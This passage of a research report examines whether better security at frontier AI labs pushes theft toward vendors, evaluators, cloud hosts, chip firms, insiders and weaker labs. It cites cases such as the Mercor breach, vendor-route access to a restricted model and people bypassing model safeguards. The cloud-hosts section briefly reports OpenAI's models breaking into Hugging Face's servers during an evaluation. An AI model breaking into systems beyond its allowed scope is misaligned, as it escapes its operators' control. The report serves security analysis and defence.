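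Although the hackers had not switched from a lab to Mercor, a buyer of the stolen data might have. The Next Web reports that Lapsus$ put the data up for auction, though no buyer is publicly known. Displacement would have occurred if a buyer had already tried and failed to get a lab's training methods directly.

Other supplier breaches have exposed much less. In November 2025 an intruder copied data from Mixpanel, a company that OpenAI used to analyse traffic on its website for developers. The data included names, email addresses and rough locations, but no passwords, conversations or model secrets. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel. A count of supplier breaches that gave this one the same weight as Mercor's would be a poor measure of how many secrets labs had lost.

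### A restricted model used through a vendor

Within weeks of the Mercor breach, information from it helped a group gain unauthorised access to a model that Anthropic had decided not to release publicly. In April 2026 Anthropic offered the model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing. A few members of a private online forum began using it the day Anthropic announced the offer, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).

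One member of the group that leaked Anthropic's model Mythos worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* that the group combined his credentials with information from the Mercor breach about Anthropic's past practices, which helped them guess where the model was. That information may have seemed worthless at Mercor. A contractor can therefore underestimate how much a breach harms its customers, because it can't know what thieves will combine the data with.

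Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos* reports that a spokesperson repeated that no Anthropic systems were affected. Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* notes that early reports did not identify the vendor.

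The group could use a restricted model but did not get its weights, so Anthropic could end the loss by cutting off access. About two weeks after the announcement, Bloomberg's source said the group still had access. The source also said that the group had avoided hacking tasks, reportedly to escape detection, and that it could use other unreleased Anthropic models. Screenshots and a live demonstration supported the claim about Mythos, but nobody has publicly confirmed the claim about other models. A criminal gang with the same access could have spent those two weeks searching for software flaws.

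David Lindner, chief security officer of the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos across the chosen organisations. A large group is hard to secure even if almost everyone in it is careful. If each of 2,000 people has a one-in-1,000 chance of misusing or losing control of their access in a month, there is an 86% chance that at least one of them will. Lindner also concluded that China must already have got in. That is possible, but the forum group's success is weak evidence for it because the group included a contractor.

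The Mythos case comes closer to displacement than the Mercor case, because Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos far more than to its other models. But there is no sign that the group had tried another route and failed. If Anthropic had sold Mythos to the public, the group's members could have bought accounts. The restriction gave them a reason to break the rules, but it did not divert a theft they would otherwise have committed against Anthropic.

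Information about Mythos had also got out through a lapse in Anthropic's own security. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that Fortune first heard of the model because details of it had been left in a publicly accessible database.

In October 2026, researchers at Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. They reached sales, human resources and IT data, including job offers, pay and internal messages, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). Abdullahi (2026) reports in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that they got in through another company's software. Anthropic said it had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and had closed the access the same day. It also said nobody had reached source code, weights or customers' conversations.

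Cathedral's researchers reported what they found, so this was not a theft. But it shows that weakly protected vendor software can give thieves a way into a leading lab, as well as an alternative target. Records of pay and job offers would also help a spy decide which employees to approach. A lab that protects only its weights may leave exposed other information that would help a thief reach them.

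### How much access should evaluators have?

An outside evaluator needs to see a lab's secrets to judge whether its models are safe, and those secrets could then leak from the evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it, such as information about computing power and training, would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish their conclusions.

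In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, access similar to that of its own staff. They work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, and Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings from what they publish, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The consulting firm Accenture will also provide evaluators. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to spend at least $1 billion on this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

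OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. No public report describes a leak through these arrangements at either company.

Some evaluators have access to secrets from several competing labs. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, which distillers also want. A thief who breached an evaluator working with four labs could therefore get secrets from all four, as with a contractor that has four customers, though the evaluator may need far less data to do its job.

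The risk also depends on where the evaluator works, so deeper access isn't always riskier. An evaluator who uses the lab's laptop in its offices is behind the lab's defences, and the lab can log what he does. One who connects from his employer's network depends partly on that employer's defences. The Mythos group got in through a vendor's environment, and moving evaluators onto the lab's machines would reduce that weakness. But evaluators would still remember what they learn, and they would depend more on the company they are judging, so they would need a protected way to publish criticism.

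Evaluators can also find weaknesses before a thief does. METR reports that one of its staff members spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, with permission, and found several new vulnerabilities. Suppose a lab has a 10% chance of losing a secret in a year, and giving evaluators access adds a separate 1% chance. If the evaluators' discoveries cut the lab's own risk to 8%, the combined risk is 1 − 0.92 × 0.99, or about 8.9%, which is lower than the original 10%. Access reduces the combined risk whenever the discoveries cut the lab's own risk below about 9.1%.

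These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has published real ones. The access is mainly meant to let outsiders check what labs say about their models, which could justify a small increase in the risk of theft. But Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. METR published its general approach to protecting confidential information in February 2026. Without a common standard, each lab has to judge for itself whether an evaluator's precautions are good enough.

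### Cloud hosts

Of all the outside organisations, cloud hosts have the most valuable thing to steal, because the weights have to be on their machines for the models to run. By the end of 2025, Anthropic had agreements to use computers from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and OpenAI had agreements with Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and CoreWeave, among others. Google runs its models mainly in its own data centres. SiliconANGLE reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft were also among the organisations that received Mythos Preview, so they could use one lab's restricted model as well as store others' files.

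A cloud host can't read an encrypted file it stores unless it has the key. But an ordinary computer has to decrypt a model's weights before it can run the model.

| Where the weights are | Usual protection | Who might still read them |
|---|---|---|
| On a disk | Encryption | Anyone who gets the key, including the host if it manages the keys |
| Moving between machines | Encryption | Anyone who controls the machine at either end |
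| In memory, while the model runs | The host's internal controls | Someone with full control of the machine |

Some cloud hosts have designed their systems to limit what their own staff can access. Amazon, for example, says its employees have no way to read customers' data in memory on its main cloud servers. The customer still has to trust that the design works and that no intruder has changed it.

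Confidential computing is meant to reduce how much a lab has to trust its cloud host. The processor keeps a protected area of memory that other software on the machine, including the host's, can't read. Before any weights arrive, the processor measures the software in that area and signs the measurement with a secret key built into the chip. The lab checks the signature and the measurement, a step called attestation. If both are correct, the lab sends the key that decrypts the weights. If the host had secretly added a program to copy the weights, the measurement would be different and the lab would withhold the key.

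RAND recommended confidential computing for model weights in 2024, and Nvidia has offered it on its main AI chips since the H100 generation. It works best against a remote intruder or a curious administrator, and less well against a thief who can touch the machine. In October 2025 academic researchers showed that equipment costing less than $1,000, connected to a server's memory, could extract the keys that attestation relies on. Confidential computing also doesn't stop a thief who logs in as an authorised user, or protect against mistakes in the lab's own software inside the protected area.

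Spies have already used a cloud host to reach its customers. In 2023 a hacking group linked to China obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge login tokens for customers' email accounts. The group read messages at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. The State Department noticed first, partly because it had paid for more detailed logs than most customers. A US government review board later called the intrusion preventable. Microsoft could not establish how the group got the key.

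There is no public sign that the group looked for AI models. The case shows that a host can give spies another way to reach many customers at once, but it does not show that those customers' own defences drove the spies there. The host would have been attractive anyway because one break-in could expose so many victims, as with the service providers in the Cloud Hopper campaign.

The breach at Fireworks is still the most direct evidence about weights, because the intruders seem to have reached customers' unfinished models. PBS reported that OpenAI's own models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation in July 2026, but no thief had chosen Hugging Face as an easier target than a lab.

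Thieves more often steal a customer's account than break into the host. In 2024 the security company Sysdig found thieves checking whether stolen credentials worked at any of ten AI services. Microsoft later took legal action against a network it calls Storm-2139, which used customers' access keys to run OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud. The network sold this access along with tools for bypassing the models' safeguards, and buyers made sexual images of celebrities and other forbidden material. In February 2025 Microsoft named four alleged members, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

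These thieves treat AI services as substitutes. A thief who tests accounts at ten services and can't get into the best-protected one will use one of the other nine, so securing one lab's accounts probably does send him elsewhere. This is the best reason in the record of AI breaches to expect target displacement. But these thefts involve models that anyone can rent, and the account's owner usually pays the bill. Neither Sysdig nor Microsoft has measured whether thefts at one service rose after another improved its security.

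### Chip firms

Nvidia designs most of the chips that train and run AI models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Companies such as Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron supply the fast memory that sits beside the processor. All these companies hold chip designs, manufacturing methods and the source code for the software that controls their products, but they don't normally need a lab's weights.

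In February 2022 intruders stole employees' credentials and confidential information from Nvidia. A group calling itself Lapsus$ claimed to have a terabyte of data and demanded that Nvidia remove a limit on how fast its graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency. Criminals soon used two of Nvidia's leaked signing certificates to make malware look like genuine Nvidia software. In March a group using the same name published about 190 gigabytes of data from Samsung. Samsung confirmed the theft of source code for its Galaxy phones and tablets, but not of any memory technology.

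TSMC's best-known case was a breach at a supplier, an alternative route to TSMC's data that apparently yielded very little. In June 2023 the ransomware gang LockBit claimed to have TSMC's data and demanded $70 million. TSMC said the data came from Kinmax, a Taiwanese supplier of computer equipment, and concerned the initial setup of servers. It said the breach had not affected its operations or its customers' information, and it stopped exchanging data with Kinmax.

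Spies have been more interested in the designs. The Taiwanese security company CyCraft reported in 2020 that a hacking group it linked to China had broken into at least seven Taiwanese chip companies over the previous two years and taken source code and chip designs. The newspaper NRC later reported that the same group had spent more than two years inside the network of the Dutch chipmaker NXP. The best-known thefts from memory makers involved employees rather than hackers.

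A stolen chip design is much harder to use than stolen weights, which run on chips that a thief can buy or rent. A thief with an Nvidia design needs a factory to make the chip, and very few companies can manufacture the most advanced ones. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns, and it is barred from selling them to China. Even with those machines, a factory has to carry out hundreds of precise steps, and much of the skill comes from its engineers' experience. A newer generation of chips may be on sale before the thief can produce the stolen one.

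Chip designs therefore can't replace weights for someone who wants a working model soon, but they could help a state that plans to train its own models for many years and can't buy enough chips. If such a state stole chip technology after giving up on stealing weights, it would be committing a different crime for the same strategic aim.

A thief could also reach a lab through a chip firm. Chip firms' software runs on the machines that hold the weights, so a thief could study stolen source code for flaws that would let him into those machines. Confidential computing makes a lab more dependent on the chipmaker, because the lab has to trust the chipmaker's software and secret keys. No one is publicly known to have used a breach at a chip firm to reach a leading lab.

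The known break-ins probably weren't responses to better security at AI labs. The attacks in Taiwan and the Netherlands came before 2021, and those on Nvidia and Samsung came before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The attack involving TSMC was later, but it looks like ordinary extortion.

### Comparing the links

A breach at a weaker target does not by itself show that theft moved there from the lab. Suppose a lab has 50 suppliers, each with a 4% chance of a breach in a year from ordinary crime. The chance that at least one is breached is 87%, and the expected number is two, even if nobody has ever tried to steal from the lab. If the lab grows and adds another 50 suppliers, the expected number rises to four. Someone who saw that rise and knew only that the lab had improved its security that year might wrongly conclude that the improvement had diverted two attacks to suppliers.

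Cheaper hacking has a similar effect. In the economic example of a thief with one attempt, the contractor could deter him by keeping his chance of success below 10%. If AI agents like the one Cathedral used cut the cost of an attempt from 10 to 1, the contractor has to keep that chance below 1%. Thieves will then attack more contractors, whatever the leading lab has done.

| Link | Main prize | Evidence of attack | Evidence of displacement |
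|---|---|---|---|
| Data contractors | Training methods and examples | Strong: Mercor confirmed that an intruder downloaded data | None: the attackers began with software that thousands of companies used |
| Vendors with access to restricted models | Use of the model | Good for Mythos, though many details come from one anonymous source | Weak: the restriction seems to have created the demand |
| Evaluators working inside labs | Internal models and knowledge of training | None | None |
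| Cloud hosts | Weights | Strong for hosts in general, but no known theft of a leading lab's weights | None for weights |
| Cloud customers' accounts | Use of models on sale to the public | Strong | Suggestive: thieves test many services, but nobody has measured a shift |
| Chip firms | Designs, manufacturing methods and source code | Strong | None: most known thefts came before labs' models were so valuable |

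The evidence of attacks is strongest where criminals can make money quickly from personal data, extortion or resold accounts. Victims are also most likely to discover these attacks, because the criminals contact them or run up a bill. A spy who copied weights from a cloud host would do neither, so the lack of known weight thefts from cloud hosts is less reassuring than the lack of displacement at Mercor, where investigators knew the cause and a gang advertised what it had taken.

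The possible losses also differ. R, the loss from a displaced attack relative to the original attack, is close to 1 for weights stolen from a cloud host. It is probably much lower for a contractor that holds parts of a training method, and for temporary use of a model it depends on how quickly the lab notices. A lab that can afford to secure only one outside organisation should usually choose its cloud host, even though contractors have had more conspicuous breaches.

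## Departing employees and insiders

A lab can secure its own servers and its cloud host's, but some people still have to work with its secrets. At the port of Rotterdam, smugglers who struggled to get into container terminals paid employees to help them, and hackers who can't get into a lab could pay its staff in the same way. Court cases since 2024 leave little doubt that insiders take secrets from AI and chip companies, but they are much weaker evidence that this happens because defences against outsiders have improved.

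Some employees copy confidential files, which usually breaks their contracts and may be a crime. Every engineer who changes jobs also takes knowledge with her, and the law lets her use her general skills and experience for a new employer, but not specific trade secrets. A rival or a foreign state can also recruit someone, either to copy files or to work for it. Displacement is most plausible in this last case because the recruiter may have tried hacking first, whereas an employee who copies files to start his own company hasn't switched from another target or method.

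### Google, xAI and Scale AI

Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, committed the best-documented theft from a leading AI company. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account, according to the trial evidence in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described the chips, network hardware and software that Google uses to train and run large models, but the charges did not concern any model's weights. Meanwhile Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

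In January 2026 a jury convicted the former Google engineer on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage charge requires proof that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria found too little evidence of that. In August he threw out the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

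On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction. It is unclear how much Google lost. Ding's lawyer told the jury his client had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

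Elon Musk's company xAI has had less success in court. In August 2025 it sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he uploaded its entire source code to a personal account. Li denies wrongdoing. A court temporarily barred him from working at OpenAI, which then withdrew its job offer, according to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the American law firm Beck Reed Riden. The suit against Li and an FBI investigation were still under way in June 2026, heise online's *AI secrets* reports.

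xAI also sued OpenAI, pointing to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at about the same time. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that case in February 2026 and, after xAI amended its complaint, dismissed it for good in June. xAI had argued that OpenAI sought its secrets by having Li give a presentation while recruiting him. Lin answered that employers routinely ask candidates about past work, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). She ruled only that xAI's allegations did not implicate OpenAI, so she did not decide whether the former employees took anything.

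Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI companies, sued its rival Mercor in September 2025, six months before hackers breached Mercor. Scale alleged that Eugene Ling, a former executive, had downloaded more than 100 confidential documents and shared them with Mercor, his new employer. According to Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor*, Mercor said that Ling had old documents in a personal account but that the company had never opened them. No court appears to have ruled on the claims. The documents reportedly included strategies for a large customer, so even if the allegations are true, the loss may have been mostly commercial.

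Lawsuits like these are becoming more common. In Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, lawyers attribute this to fierce competition for engineers and the weakness of other legal protections for AI technology. The increase in lawsuits therefore does not necessarily mean that theft has increased.

### TSMC and Samsung

Chen Li-ming left the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC for the local subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, which makes chipmaking equipment. Prosecutors told Focus Taiwan (2026) that he repeatedly asked former colleagues for technical secrets between 2023 and 2025, and that the group photographed information about TSMC's most advanced manufacturing process. In April 2026 a court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison and imposed a suspended fine of NT$150 million (about $4.8 million) on the subsidiary (Taipei Times, 2026). The court found that he had wanted to do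 better in his new job (AFP, *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer in trade secrets case*, 2026). In July Taiwan's Supreme Court made the sentences of two former TSMC employees final (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*, 2026).

Another TSMC case may involve recruitment by a state. In July 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors indicted a former deputy manager for allegedly copying 21 confidential documents. The case grew out of an investigation into a suspected spy network linked to the Chinese military, according to James (2026) in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*.

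In December 2025 South Korean prosecutors charged a group that included former Samsung employees over memory-chip technology that allegedly reached a Chinese manufacturer. The prosecutors say one researcher copied hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand. File-transfer logs don't record handwritten notes or photographs of a screen, so controls on copying may already be changing how insiders steal. That would be tactical displacement caused by a company's controls on its own staff rather than its defences against hackers.

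### What an engineer can remember

The size of model weights protects them against insiders as well as hackers. If a lab let only one gigabyte a day leave its servers, a thief would need more than five years to copy a two-terabyte model, but less than ten minutes to send the text of 2,000 pages, about as many as Ding took. A lab can also run a model without letting anyone see its weights, but researchers need to see a training method to improve it.

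Nobody can memorise millions of lines of code, which may be why some departing employees copy files. But a researcher can remember which approach worked, roughly what settings it needed and which alternatives failed. Knowing what failed can save a rival months of experiments, and passing on that knowledge leaves hardly any trace.

Even when someone has copied files, it is hard to prove that a rival used them. Beck Reed Riden points out that developers don't fully understand how their models work, so they may be unable to trace an ability to a particular document. In an earlier case about self-driving cars, a court accepted indirect evidence. A start-up had demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after its founder left his old employer, and an expert testified that nobody could have developed it independently in that time. AI labs release models with new abilities so often that a sudden improvement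 would be weaker evidence.

Engineers change labs often. SignalFire, an American venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that 80% of the people Anthropic hired were still there two years later, compared with 67% at OpenAI. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Presumably most of those who moved broke no rules. A rival that can hire people who know the leader's methods has less need to steal those methods, regardless of the leader's network security.

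### The case for letting engineers move

Many of the leading American labs are in California. Since 1872 the state has refused to enforce most non-compete agreements, which bar employees from joining a competitor for a fixed period. Its courts also reject the doctrine of "inevitable disclosure", which lets employers in some other states argue that a former employee will inevitably use their secrets in a similar job. A Californian court reasoned that the doctrine would in effect turn ordinary employment contracts into non-competes. A company in California must instead show that someone improperly acquired, disclosed or used its secret.

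The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this rule helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston, because ideas spread as engineers changed jobs. Matthew Johnson, Michael Lipsitz and Alison Pei tested the broader claim in 2023 by comparing American states that changed their laws. A typical move towards stricter enforcement of non-competes reduced patenting by 16 to 19% over the next ten years. Patents are an imperfect measure for AI, since labs keep many of their best methods secret. However, the economist Jessica Jeffers found that established firms in knowledge-intensive industries invested more when states enforced non-competes more strictly, although fewer new firms started.

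One-year non-competes could protect labs' methods quite well. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, rivals will need only about a third as much after a year, and much of what a departing engineer knows will be out of date. But non-competes would also stop the leading lab from hiring its rivals' engineers, and they might not bind someone who moves to a country whose courts ignore them. For a government that worries mainly about foreign competitors, a rule that keeps engineers out of domestic rivals but not foreign ones could be worse than no rule.

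### Did better defences drive insiders to steal?

None of these cases meets the three conditions for displacement. There is no public sign that the companies had just improved their defences against outsiders, or that whoever stood to gain from the thefts had tried to break in and failed. Prosecutors said Ding began stealing while a Chinese start-up was trying to recruit him, and Chen wanted to win orders. Both would have had the same motive even if their employers' networks had been easy to hack.

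The alleged spy network is the most likely exception. Hackers linked to China had broken into Taiwanese chip companies years earlier, so Chinese intelligence may have used both methods. But nobody has shown that Chinese intelligence turned to the TSMC manager because hacking had stopped working. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts who rated human methods so feasible that a spy might well start with them.

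A rise in insiders' share of thefts after labs improved their security would suggest displacement, but researchers also need the number of insider thefts, because the share can rise when insiders steal no more than before. Suppose outsiders commit eight thefts a year and insiders two. If better security stops six of the outsiders' thefts, the insider share rises from 20% to 50% even though insiders still commit only two. If insider thefts instead rise to five, and the three extra thefts come from blocked outsiders, half of the blocked thefts have moved to insiders, so D is 0.5.

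Researchers also need to allow for better detection, because labs often tighten security against outsiders and insiders together. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted its systems' internet connections and limited which employees could learn about sensitive projects. A lab that starts watching its staff more closely will probably catch insiders it would once have missed.

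Attempts to recruit staff would be more useful evidence than completed thefts, because a lab can count reported approaches without catching a thief. If a lab's employees reported more offers of money after it secured its network, while employees at similar labs that changed nothing reported no increase, that would be good evidence of a shift from hacking to recruiting employees. Larger offers would also suggest a shift, since access through an employee is worth more when other routes are closed. The evidence would be stronger still if investigators could show that a recruiter had first tried to hack the lab.

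The loss from each displaced theft matters too. An insider may do more damage than the hacker he replaces, because he often knows which files are valuable and can explain them to a buyer. In that case R would be above 1.

### Controls on staff and their costs

| Control | What it can stop | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on who can see a secret | Theft by people who don't need it | Theft by people who do | Researchers can't build on work they can't see |
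| A second person's approval for copying weights | Theft by one person acting alone | Methods that people remember | Slower work |
| Monitoring of file transfers | Large or unusual copying | Photographs and handwritten notes | Less privacy, and suspicion of innocent staff |
| Checks when someone leaves | Files on company devices | Knowledge, and files copied long before | Resentment among people who may later be partners or customers |

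Of these controls, only access limits do much to protect knowledge in people's heads. If each of 1,000 people has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking a method in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 63%. If only 50 people know it, the chance is 5%. But those 50 may take longer to improve the method without their colleagues' ideas, and if the lab falls behind as a result, it will have less worth stealing.

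The uploads described at Ding's trial ended in April 2023, eight months before he resigned, so an exit check of his last few weeks would have missed them. The 2024 indictment alleged that in December 2023 he signed a statement saying he had deleted Google's confidential information, while the files were still in his account.

Continuous monitoring can catch such uploads earlier, but most of the people it flags may be innocent. Suppose two of a lab's 2,000 employees are stealing, and the software flags 90% of thieves and 1% of everyone else. It will flag about 20 innocent people and probably both thieves, so about nine in ten of the people flagged will be innocent. Investigators can clear most of them quietly if they treat an alert as a reason to look further rather than as an accusation. The same software could reveal who has contacted a regulator or journalist about a safety problem, so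 labs need a channel for such reports that managers can't monitor.

Suspicion can also fall on people because of where they were born. From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage. Near the end of the programme, Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed American academics of Chinese descent and found that 61% had thought about leaving the country. That doesn't mean they left, and few of those surveyed worked at AI companies. But many researchers at the leading labs were born in China, and a lab that singles them out could drive some to the competitors it fears. It can reduce that risk by monitoring everyone with the same access in the same way.

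## Trailing labs and open models as second-best targets

A thief who can't get the leading lab's secrets from its servers, suppliers or staff may settle for a rival's. How much this reduces the loss from theft depends on how far behind the rival's models are and how easy they are to steal. Researchers measure the capability gap every few weeks, but hardly anyone outside the labs can compare the labs' security.

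### The gap between labs

Artificial Analysis, a testing company, scores models on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine sets of difficult tests in areas such as coding and physics. Anthropic's best public model scores 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The scores below for OpenAI and Google come from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), published on 17 November. The scores for open-weight models, which anyone can download, come from Artificial Analysis (2026), published three weeks earlier.

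| Model | Developer | Score | Points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 62 | 3 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 60 | 5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open weights promised) | Moonshot AI | 46 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 (weights released) | DeepSeek and Z.AI | 32 | 33 |

Very little time separates the top three companies. Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in the index on 28 October, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), so a thief who stole it on 17 November would have had the model that led three weeks earlier.

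The leading lab also changes often. Artificial Analysis (2026) had Anthropic nearly 5 points ahead of every other lab in June and OpenAI within one point by July, then reported a tie in September. Using its own index, the research group Epoch AI calculates that GPT-4 led for about a year from March 2023 and that no model since has led for much more than three months.

But the gap can be much wider. On Epoch's scale, the best OpenAI and Anthropic models both scored about 161 in June 2026, and Google's best scored 155. OpenAI had reached almost 155 the previous December, so Google was about six months behind. These scores are uncertain by several points, but Google still seems to have gone from well behind to first place in under five months.

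Rankings also depend on the test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a set of tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, but thought it was bad at software engineering. A thief who wants a model for one purpose may not see the overall leader as the best target.

### The gap to open weights

Open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026, according to Epoch AI. Epoch counted an open model as caught up with an older closed one if its score was not significantly lower. When Epoch required a higher score, the gap grew to six months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives a June estimate of 3.4 months, but this only shows how long ago a closed model reached the same score as the open model GLM-5.2. Claude Fable 5, the leader at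 the time, scored 9 points higher.

Public tests probably make open models look better than they are, because developers can train models specifically for those tests. In October Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that 60% of the score depends on private questions or answers. The gap between the leader and the best open model grew from 3 points to 12. That open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had not yet been released. The best models with released weights were 26 points behind the leader and scored lower than Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models.

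Open models trail the leading closed models in hacking skills by about half a year. Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the open model GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026, using the newer GLM-5.3. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest American models.

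### Models that labs haven't released

A thief inside a lab can also take unreleased models, so the gap that matters to him may differ from the public one. Suppose the leader's best public model is one month ahead of its rival's. If the leader also has a private model four months ahead of its public one, while the rival's private model is only one month ahead of its own, the real gap is 1 + 4 − 1, or four months. If the rival's private model is further ahead of its public one than the leader's is, the real gap is smaller than the public one, or the rival may even be ahead.

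Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking skills. Epoch also warns that its estimate of the gap between open-weight models and the leading ones may be too low, because leading labs don't always release their most capable models. Nobody outside the labs can calculate the gap between their private models, so a spy might have to break in to learn which lab has the best one.

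### Are trailing labs easier to rob?

Labs don't publish their security levels, so the best-known comparison is an informal estimate from May 2025. In *Security*, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on reaching SL5, guessed that most frontier labs had nearly reached SL2 and were moving towards SL3. She thought a few very advanced labs might have begun some SL4 work and that others were much less secure. She did not say which labs were in each group, and the estimate is now 18 months old.

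Labs have mostly published promises and claims about their security. In February 2025 Google DeepMind recommended protection ranging from SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had introduced protections against theft by most criminals, though not by the most capable states. In August 2025 xAI said its security was good enough to stop a motivated thief without state backing. Outsiders can't check these claims, and labs can withdraw promises. *Ningún laboratorio de IA pasa de un C+* (TIC's en la Web, July 2026) reported that labs had been dropping safety commitments they once advertised.

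In mid-2026, seven experts graded nine AI companies for the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit. They used public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. The grades below come from TIC's en la Web and the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

| Grade | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ | C | C | D+ |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
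| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C | C− |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− | D+ |

xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received an F in the 2026 AI Safety Index. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) had described a growing divide between the top three companies and others such as xAI, Meta and DeepSeek. A similar divide in protection against theft is plausible, but the grades don't establish it. None of the index's six categories is specifically about theft, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* notes that the grades don't come from an independent audit.

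Tests can contradict such ratings. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI measured how much it would cost to make four models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for less than $300. This put Google in the bottom half of the test, although the ratings place it in the top group. But FAR.AI tested protection against misuse by customers, and a lab with weak safeguards may still guard its servers well. No one has published a similar test of how hard it is to steal from each lab.

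The three leading labs are therefore probably harder to steal from than most others, but there is no good evidence about which of the three has the weakest security.

### What a delay is worth

Suppose the best model a state can build is 12 months behind the leader's. Stealing the leader's model would move the state forward 12 months, and stealing from a lab three months behind the leader would move it forward nine. If hardening the leader diverts every attempt to that trailing lab, and the attempts succeed just as often there, the state's gain from theft still falls by a quarter.

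More generally, let g be how many months the trailing lab is behind the leader, and s how many months the state is behind the leader. R, the loss from a displaced theft relative to the original, is (s − g) / s, so hardening the leader prevents g / s of the loss. If the trailing lab is easier to rob, R is larger. In the earlier example, a thief with one attempt had a 30% chance of success at the leader and a 40% chance at the trailing lab. An attack on the leader then gains 0.3 × 12, or 3.6 months on average. An attack on a lab three months behind gains 0.4 × 9, which is also 3.6 months, so hardening the leader prevents none of the expected loss.

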